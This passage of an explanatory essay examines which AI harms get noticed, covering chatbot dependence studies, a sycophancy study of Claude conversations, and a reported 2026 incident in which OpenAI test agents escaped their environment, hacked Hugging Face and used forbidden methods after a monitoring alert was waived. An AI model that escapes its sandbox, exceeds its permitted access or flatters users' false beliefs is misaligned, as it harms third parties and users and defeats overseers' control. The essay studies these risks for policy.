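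*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by MIT and OpenAI researchers, came closer to testing for harm. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, saw other people less and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores.

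But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot. People who became lonelier during the month might have used it more as a result. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Average use was about five minutes a day, so the study is weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. The randomised comparisons gave mixed results. For example, people assigned to discuss personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics.

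In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for ways a chatbot might undermine a user's judgement by encouraging false beliefs, making moral judgements for the user, or taking over personal decisions. An AI model rated each conversation on a scale from "none" to "severe" so that researchers didn't have to read private messages.

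About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. This most often happened when Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed, such as that the government was persecuting them. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds ranged from under 1% for software development to about 8% for relationships and lifestyle.

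These figures measure the potential for harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a moderate case rated as severe would still fall within that margin.

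Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which helps explain why the GPT-4o problem was not stopped before release. A company that trains a model to please its users can make this harm worse while its satisfaction scores improve. The share of conversations flagged also seems to have risen during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had changed or different people were leaving feedback.

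Legislators responded much faster than they had to leaded petrol. In October 2025, a year after the Florida lawsuit, California passed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly to take a break. China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable customised humanlike agents beforehand.

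This looks like an overlooked harm that people noticed early, though its total size is unknown. California's law mostly covers suicide and children, the most salient part of the problem. It does much less for an adult whose chatbot agrees with everything he says, although such cases are probably more common. As with lead, the companies that sell the product hold most of the evidence about it, though Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of theirs, including unfavorable results.

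### What the public notices

It is hard to know whether ordinary users would have spotted such problems sooner. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025. Each participant read about someone using a fictional chatbot, for example to find a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy. Half had to suggest what might go wrong. The others were also told what did go wrong and judged how likely it was.

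Participants mostly thought of faults they could see in the chatbot's answers. Among those who had to suggest a failure, about 28% mentioned poor answers and 27% mentioned made-up information. They rarely mentioned people using AI maliciously, or companies misusing personal data and copyrighted work, although both appear often in public records of AI incidents. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice the failures they experience directly and tend to miss those that begin earlier, when a company designs or releases a system.

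This partly supports the idea that people overlook hidden harms. But when the researchers asked more generally about AI's impact, the most common worries were lost jobs (13%), environmental damage (12%) and a decline in creativity and critical thinking (10%), which are all diffuse harms. People also rated physical injuries as less likely than other harms, so dread didn't seem to inflate their estimates. They may have learned about the diffuse harms from the news, much as people learned to worry about smoking.

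Most participants were AI enthusiasts. About 93% used generative AI, and most of those users considered themselves proficient. Most situations also cast the participant as Waso's user, which may have discouraged people from thinking about criminals. Only about 20 people saw each version, so comparisons between individual situations are rough.

None of the survey's 24 situations involved an AI agent breaking out of a test or a person becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, so the survey can't show whether people would have overlooked either harm. One participant did mention using chatbots "as companions and for emotional support", but as an example of what AI was good for.

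### AI agents acting outside their limits

An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a task by taking many steps on its own, such as writing and running programs. Researchers worried about such systems long before any existed. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue exactly the goal people had given it, with results they didn't want. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off. Others thought these worries were a distraction. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

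In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they reached Hugging Face's live servers and obtained passwords and some internal data. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said the agents were trying to complete its tests of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic and Meta then said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

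OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI's investigation also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour by sometimes rewarding agents that succeeded through forbidden methods. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the company called the breach as much a failure of *alignment* as of security. A failure of alignment means that the agents' behaviour didn't match what their developers intended.

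OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The warnings came earlier, in May and June, so the account of how OpenAI handled them comes mainly from OpenAI.

This case is hard to reconcile with the argument that people prevent what they fear. The harm was salient and had been a theme of films and novels for decades. Some of the people who said they feared it ran the companies building the systems. They had also taken precautions, including isolated test environments and monitoring tools, but these failed.

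One reason may be that the early signs were much less noticeable than the disaster people had imagined. An alert about unusual network activity looks like any other alert, and most alerts are harmless. The May observation was also a near miss, and Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses can make people less careful.

The breach also arose from a precaution. Developers test agents' hacking skills partly to find out how dangerous the agents are, but a test that encourages agents to find security flaws also encourages them to find flaws in the test itself. This is a countervailing risk, though without such tests companies would not know what their models can do.

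Competition probably mattered too. Schubert expected people to sleepwalk into disasters when each party leaves the sacrifices needed for prevention to the others. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 gave up some time and perhaps some credit, but an AI company that stops work may lose customers and investors to a rival that continues.

Fear and foresight didn't prevent the breach, but a defender of the argument could reply that the damage was limited and that people are now reacting to it, so the catastrophe may still be averted. Axios reports that OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed its next model, Astra. The reply has some force, because the breach was far from the loss of control that the gravest warnings describe. But if every failure counts as the start of successful prevention, no evidence could count against the argument.

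### The response to the 2026 incidents

American politicians began to act soon after OpenAI (2026) described the incident in a statement on 21 July:

- Two days later, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- In August, Alabama's attorney general demanded documents from OpenAI, and other states asked the company to preserve its records.
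- On 3 September, Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reported that a Democrat and a Republican were introducing a bill to set security standards for agents.
- Later that month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. It calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary.
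- On 19 November, 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, founded a group to work on AI safety. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that a founder cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason.

The bills were still proposals in early December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that Democrats will try to pass new rules when they take control of Congress in January, perhaps with some Republican support, but Trump objects to anything that might slow the industry.

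It is unclear how much of this activity was a response to the breach. A Republican had introduced a bill on advanced models in June, before the breach happened. In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill, which LaCasse's sources in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* attributed largely to the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher. A resignation in protest may be easier to understand than a technical report.

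Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so the poll can't show how many voters were thinking about agents. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are much easier to see than a fault in a model's training.

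The proposals differ in how well they address what went wrong. The power to shut down dangerous models would help only if officials knew when to use it, and in June 2026 the warnings were inside OpenAI. Outside auditors might have seen them if they had been there all the time, but could easily have missed them on a yearly visit. A duty to report such warnings promptly to someone outside the company would address the June failure more directly, though companies might then hesitate to look for warnings.

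## Assessing AI risks deliberately

After the July 2026 breach, legislators mostly proposed rules against the kind of accident that had just happened. *Deliberate risk assessment* means estimating and comparing risks by a stated method rather than by how alarming they feel. For AI, it has to correct two errors: forgetting how people react to feared harms and overlooking harms that frighten nobody. Researchers have learned a fair amount about which AI risks get attention, but much less about which methods direct that attention better.

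### Catastrophes without a decisive moment

Most writing about AI and human extinction describes a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and thinks it has crowded out an accumulative one. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can cause many smaller harms that people usually treat as ethical or social problems. They include manipulation, surveillance, security threats, economic instability and violations of rights.
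2. Economic, political and military systems depend on one another, so damage in one spreads to the rest and can come back amplified. For example, a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with still more surveillance.
3. Enough of these disruptions could leave society so fragile that a modest shock would cause a collapse it never recovered from.
4. An existential catastrophe could therefore happen without any AI system powerful enough to cause one alone, and people who prepare only for the decisive kind would miss it.

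She illustrates this with an imaginary 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. The thought experiment includes no probabilities, so it can show that such a future is conceivable but not that it is likely.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe *gradual disempowerment*, which doesn't require a collapse:

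1. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's labour, thinking and consent.
2. As AI systems take over more of this work, institutions need people less.
3. People then lose some of their formal control, such as voting and consumer choice, and also the informal influence that came from being needed.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend in another. A company that no longer depends on workers can still lobby the government they vote for.
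5. Humanity could therefore lose its influence permanently without a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and without any system visibly turning against its makers.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who are losing their jobs and rights organise, protest and vote, and he thinks a forecast that leaves this out is unlikely to come true. This omission is close to Schubert's sleepwalk bias, applied to slow disasters. The objection is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative path allows for temporary recoveries and whose surveillance example includes citizens who resist. But their resistance only brings more surveillance, so the objection mostly stands. Jedlička also suggests that the worst disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of powerful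 AI, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank.

His objection works best where the victims can recognise the harm. A translator whose clients have all switched to AI knows why the work has stopped, but parents in 1965 couldn't see that leaded petrol was harming their children. Mass unemployment would probably provoke a reaction long before people had lost all their influence, whereas a slow decline in people's judgement might not provoke one.

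*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, guesses that this kind of catastrophe is about ten times less likely than one caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. It adds that handing decisions to AI could be an improvement if the AI were aligned, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. It also asks why people couldn't respond to the problems as they emerge. Kulveit's fourth step partly answers this, because people who are losing influence over governments and markets are losing their means of responding. This matters less if the problems become obvious while people still have enough influence to act.

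Other critics argue that people could live well with less power. Aristocrats lost much of their standing during industrialisation, for example, but not all of them became poorer. People without jobs might similarly live on shares in AI companies or on taxes on those companies. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since industrial societies still needed human workers, soldiers and taxpayers.

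It is also unclear what control humanity has to lose. The researcher Ben Garfinkel points out on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that complex states should follow. He suggests more precise versions of the worry about losing control, for instance that individuals will have unusually little influence over their own lives, or will be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in. Researchers could at least ask people about both.

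### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

Many critics of AI companies agree that attention goes to the wrong harms, but they blame the talk of extinction itself. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the distraction argument and restate it in two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
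- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for AI systems that don't exist yet.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from the harms AI is doing today.

The philosophers dispute both premises. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the fear and the growth of investment in generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives were prominent in policy debates in other industries too, where they usually played risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The amount of attention isn't fixed either, and someone who starts to worry about extinction may become more interested in AI's other harms.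 The philosophers accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money cleaning training data, which would do little about the dangers people fear could cause extinction.

One of these writers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, though their evidence is easy to check. The greater weakness is that much of this evidence is about trends. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while the fear of extinction spread, but it might have grown faster without that fear.

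An experiment can avoid this problem by controlling what people read. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms (such as biased decisions), or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

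This is good evidence that the headlines don't distract the public in the way critics describe. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a person answering a survey can worry about everything without having to choose, while a parliament has limited time and a company has a limited number of safety researchers. To test the claim for institutions, researchers would have to track budgets and working hours. A few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

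### A ranking by 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to choose which AI risks to prioritize, a choice that surveys of worry usually don't require. They ran a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

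The study covered 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something the researchers considered comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that nobody took additional precautions against AI's risks, and again assuming that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

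| Risk | Severity without new precautions (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Diffuse harms ranked high, with power centralisation and false information both in the top five. With pragmatic precautions, five of the 24 risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%, including power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

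The researchers also asked all the experts, whatever their specialism, which three risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralisation second with 23.5%. Surprisingly, overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, ranked 8th in concern but only 20th in severity.

Here a mostly diffuse harm attracted more concern than its severity score would justify. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply worried too much about sudden disasters and too little about slow harms. Saeri and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Experts may find risks outside their own field more salient, or they may have cared about something that the severity scale didn't fully capture.

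The scale probably explains at least some of the gap. It listed ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, pollution and breaches of privacy, but had no category for loneliness, dependence or poorer judgement. The researchers acknowledge that the scale's levels may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change. Its five-year limit also understates any harm that takes decades to build up. Salience may also have contributed, since the survey began the month after the August 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI, but nobody has tested either explanation.

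The gap may also be smaller than it looks. The five highest severity scores are within 0.05 points of each other. If the lower scores are equally close, a small difference could move a risk several places. The two rankings also came from different groups, since only 111 of the experts claimed expertise in overreliance.

The percentages deserve caution. US agencies value preventing a death at very roughly $10 million, so a million deaths would equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold for the same level. An expert who pictured a costly wave of cybercrime could therefore have given the same answer as one who pictured a pandemic. The panelists were also specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with strong records do.

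### Worry about what nobody can analyse

In a second post, Garfinkel gives another reason why concern might not match danger, arguing that people who study threats to human survival worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Many risks look alarming at first, and he thinks closer study would make us less worried about roughly nine in ten of them. Scientists can study climate change with tested models and historical records, but for misaligned AI they have had to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments and today's systems, which may differ greatly from future ones. The alarm about AI may have lasted partly because nobody has been able to rule the danger out.

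Suppose ten risks each seem to have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If analysts studied them all properly, they might find that nine have a 1% chance and one has a 91% chance, which still averages 10%. Now suppose one of the ten can't be studied. Its estimate will stay at 10%, above nearly all the others, although nothing suggests it is more dangerous than the others first seemed.

Garfinkel doesn't think this makes the concern irrational. The unstudied risk might be the one with the 91% chance, so it can make sense to work on it even though the work will probably look misguided afterwards. Difficulty also can't fully explain which risks get attention. Gradual disempowerment is harder to picture than a sudden takeover and at least as hard to analyse, but Kasirzadeh thinks discussions of extinction have given such slow routes far less attention.

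Experts' past forecasts about AI don't provide a simple correction either. In 2021, forecasters expected the best AI system to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but the best score was about 50%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with strong records gave 2.3%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025.

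But the specialists who forecast the results of the 2025 laboratory trial made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to help novices far more than it did. These few cases suggest that experts underestimate how quickly AI will pass tests, and may overestimate how quickly this will change what people can do. An assessor who knows only about the underestimates might raise every estimate of harm. Diffuse harms have no comparable record, because hardly anyone has published forecasts of them precise enough to check.

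### Which harms have thresholds

Several AI companies have *safety frameworks*, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities and state what precautions the company will take if a model reaches one. OpenAI's April 2025 version tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic has set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research. Google DeepMind's framework covers similar risks, and in 2025 the company added harmful manipulation.

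The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess four risks from their most advanced models: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Companies define the levels of risk themselves, but the levels must be measurable.

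OpenAI's rules for choosing which harms to track explain most of the omissions. A harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Emotional dependence and the loss of skills would be hard to fit under the last condition, and there is no agreed way to measure them before a model is released. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked areas in the same version and said it would address persuasion through other policies. California's 2025 law on advanced models has a similar gap, because it defines a catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or damage that could result from a single incident.

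Leaving these harms out is partly sensible, because a threshold that nobody can measure wouldn't restrict anyone. Some of them also aren't properties of a model. Laboratory tests can't show, for example, how many employers will use a model to replace staff. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the result of many AI systems becoming part of society, with no single system or event to blame. Managing it would therefore depend mostly on later decisions about how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their jobs.

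But if a harm must be measured before it gets attention, it can go unmeasured, as happened with lead. This can change quickly once the harm becomes conspicuous. In October 2025, after the lawsuits and the trouble with GPT-4o, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Unlike crossing a threshold, however, a poor result on a standard test doesn't commit the company to any particular action.

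### Comparing the methods

People have proposed several ways to make assessment less dependent on fear. None has been properly tested on AI, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

| Method | Error it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring severity apart from concern | Both | Harms missing from the scale score low |
| Conditional forecasts | Forgetting that people will react | Hard to check for one-off disasters |
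| Tracking slow indicators | Overlooking diffuse harms | Hard to tell whether AI caused a change |
| Incident reporting | Mostly ignoring warnings of sudden harms | Misses harms that produce no incident |
| Scheduled revision | Both | Revisions can follow convenience instead of evidence |
| Resilience | Both, without needing a forecast | Weak against irreversible harms |

Scoring severity separately can expose a mismatch. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1987 ranking did this for radon, though the agency had little freedom to act on it. The Delphi study suggests a way to improve assessments of AI risk. Researchers could ask the same people both questions, add categories for mental health and independent judgement, and report how the ranking changes under different scales. For example, if overreliance rose from 20th to 8th when the scale included loneliness, the disagreement would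 be about what counts as harm.

Conditional forecasts make people state what response they expect. The Delphi study's two scenarios were a rough version of such forecasts. Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe were lower in the scenario with pragmatic precautions, by about 44% for dangerous capabilities and about 39% for power centralisation. But the researchers did not specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

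Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found evidence in *Why They Disagree* that such forecasts would address much of the dispute. They used several language models to identify the premises of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, and two people checked the results for thirty speakers. On extinction and jobs, optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. In a separate episode, Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled, argued in effect that nobody gets a second chance after an extinction. Both could give probabilities for how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

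Forecasts would help less with AI companions. One podcast guest cited measured reductions in loneliness, and another didn't dispute them but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the right thing to measure. Koçak and colleagues found that definitions and values mattered much more in this debate than in the other two. But podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give in public may differ from their real ones.

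A useful conditional forecast should also say who is expected to act. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He assumed people would then switch the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system might manipulate people or find resources of its own, so the chances to intervene before anyone builds one are more reliable, though these also depend on particular people acting. Forecasters could ask how often a company's staff will stop a test after a monitoring tool raises an alert. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after such an alert. These decisions happen many times, unlike extinction, so forecasters can learn from them how often to expect people to act.

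Tracking indicators that change slowly means choosing measurements before anyone is alarmed and repeating them for years. Some researchers have proposed an index of how much agency people are losing to AI, and Anthropic's study of conversations that could distort users' judgement is a possible starting point. Detecting small changes requires large samples. If loneliness among American adults rose from 20% to 21%, about 2.6 million more people would be lonely, but two surveys of 10,000 people each would miss the change more often than not.

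A larger survey could find an increase in harm without showing that AI caused it. Showing the cause would require a comparison group of unexposed people, which researchers studying leaded petrol lacked. Companies could release some features to randomly chosen users first and compare them with users still waiting. This would be easy for a new voice or memory feature, but it wouldn't measure effects on people who don't use the product, such as voters who stop trusting genuine videos.

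Incident reporting works best for sudden harms, because someone can say what happened and when. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses in return for some protection from penalties. Flying has become much safer since then, though nobody can say how much these reports contributed. The EU's code requires companies to report serious incidents, within ten days if someone has died. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents used the internet without permission and apparently hurt nobody. The ten-day deadline would not have helped in that case, but a system modelled on NASA's would have collected a report of the incident.

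Reports can reveal a diffuse harm only if many of them describe the same pattern, and people won't report the harm unless they suspect its cause. A student who has gradually stopped thinking through problems without a chatbot has no incident to report.

Scheduled reviews make assessors reconsider a risk even when nothing dramatic has happened. The ozone treaty benefited from this, and the rules on recombinant DNA grew looser as evidence of safety accumulated. For AI, a yearly review might be too slow for dangerous abilities but reasonable for effects on loneliness or employment. However, companies may revise their rules for reasons other than new evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Scheduled reviews don't remove competitive pressure, but requiring companies to publish the evidence for each change would make it easier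 to tell whether the change was justified.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who examined the 2024 election deepfakes, think estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend *resilience*, meaning a society's ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check orders for parts of dangerous viruses, and software companies can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Both measures would be useful even if fears about AI were exaggerated, because people also commit biological attacks and cyberattacks without AI.

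Resilience can protect against some harms that nobody predicted, which none of the other methods do reliably. A country with good unemployment insurance can cope better with job losses whether AI, trade or a recession caused them. Resilience can still lead to over-prevention, because a government can't strengthen everything and has to guess which weaknesses matter. It also can't help people who have already died. And if Kasirzadeh or Kulveit is right, the slow damage would affect the institutions meant to manage the recovery.
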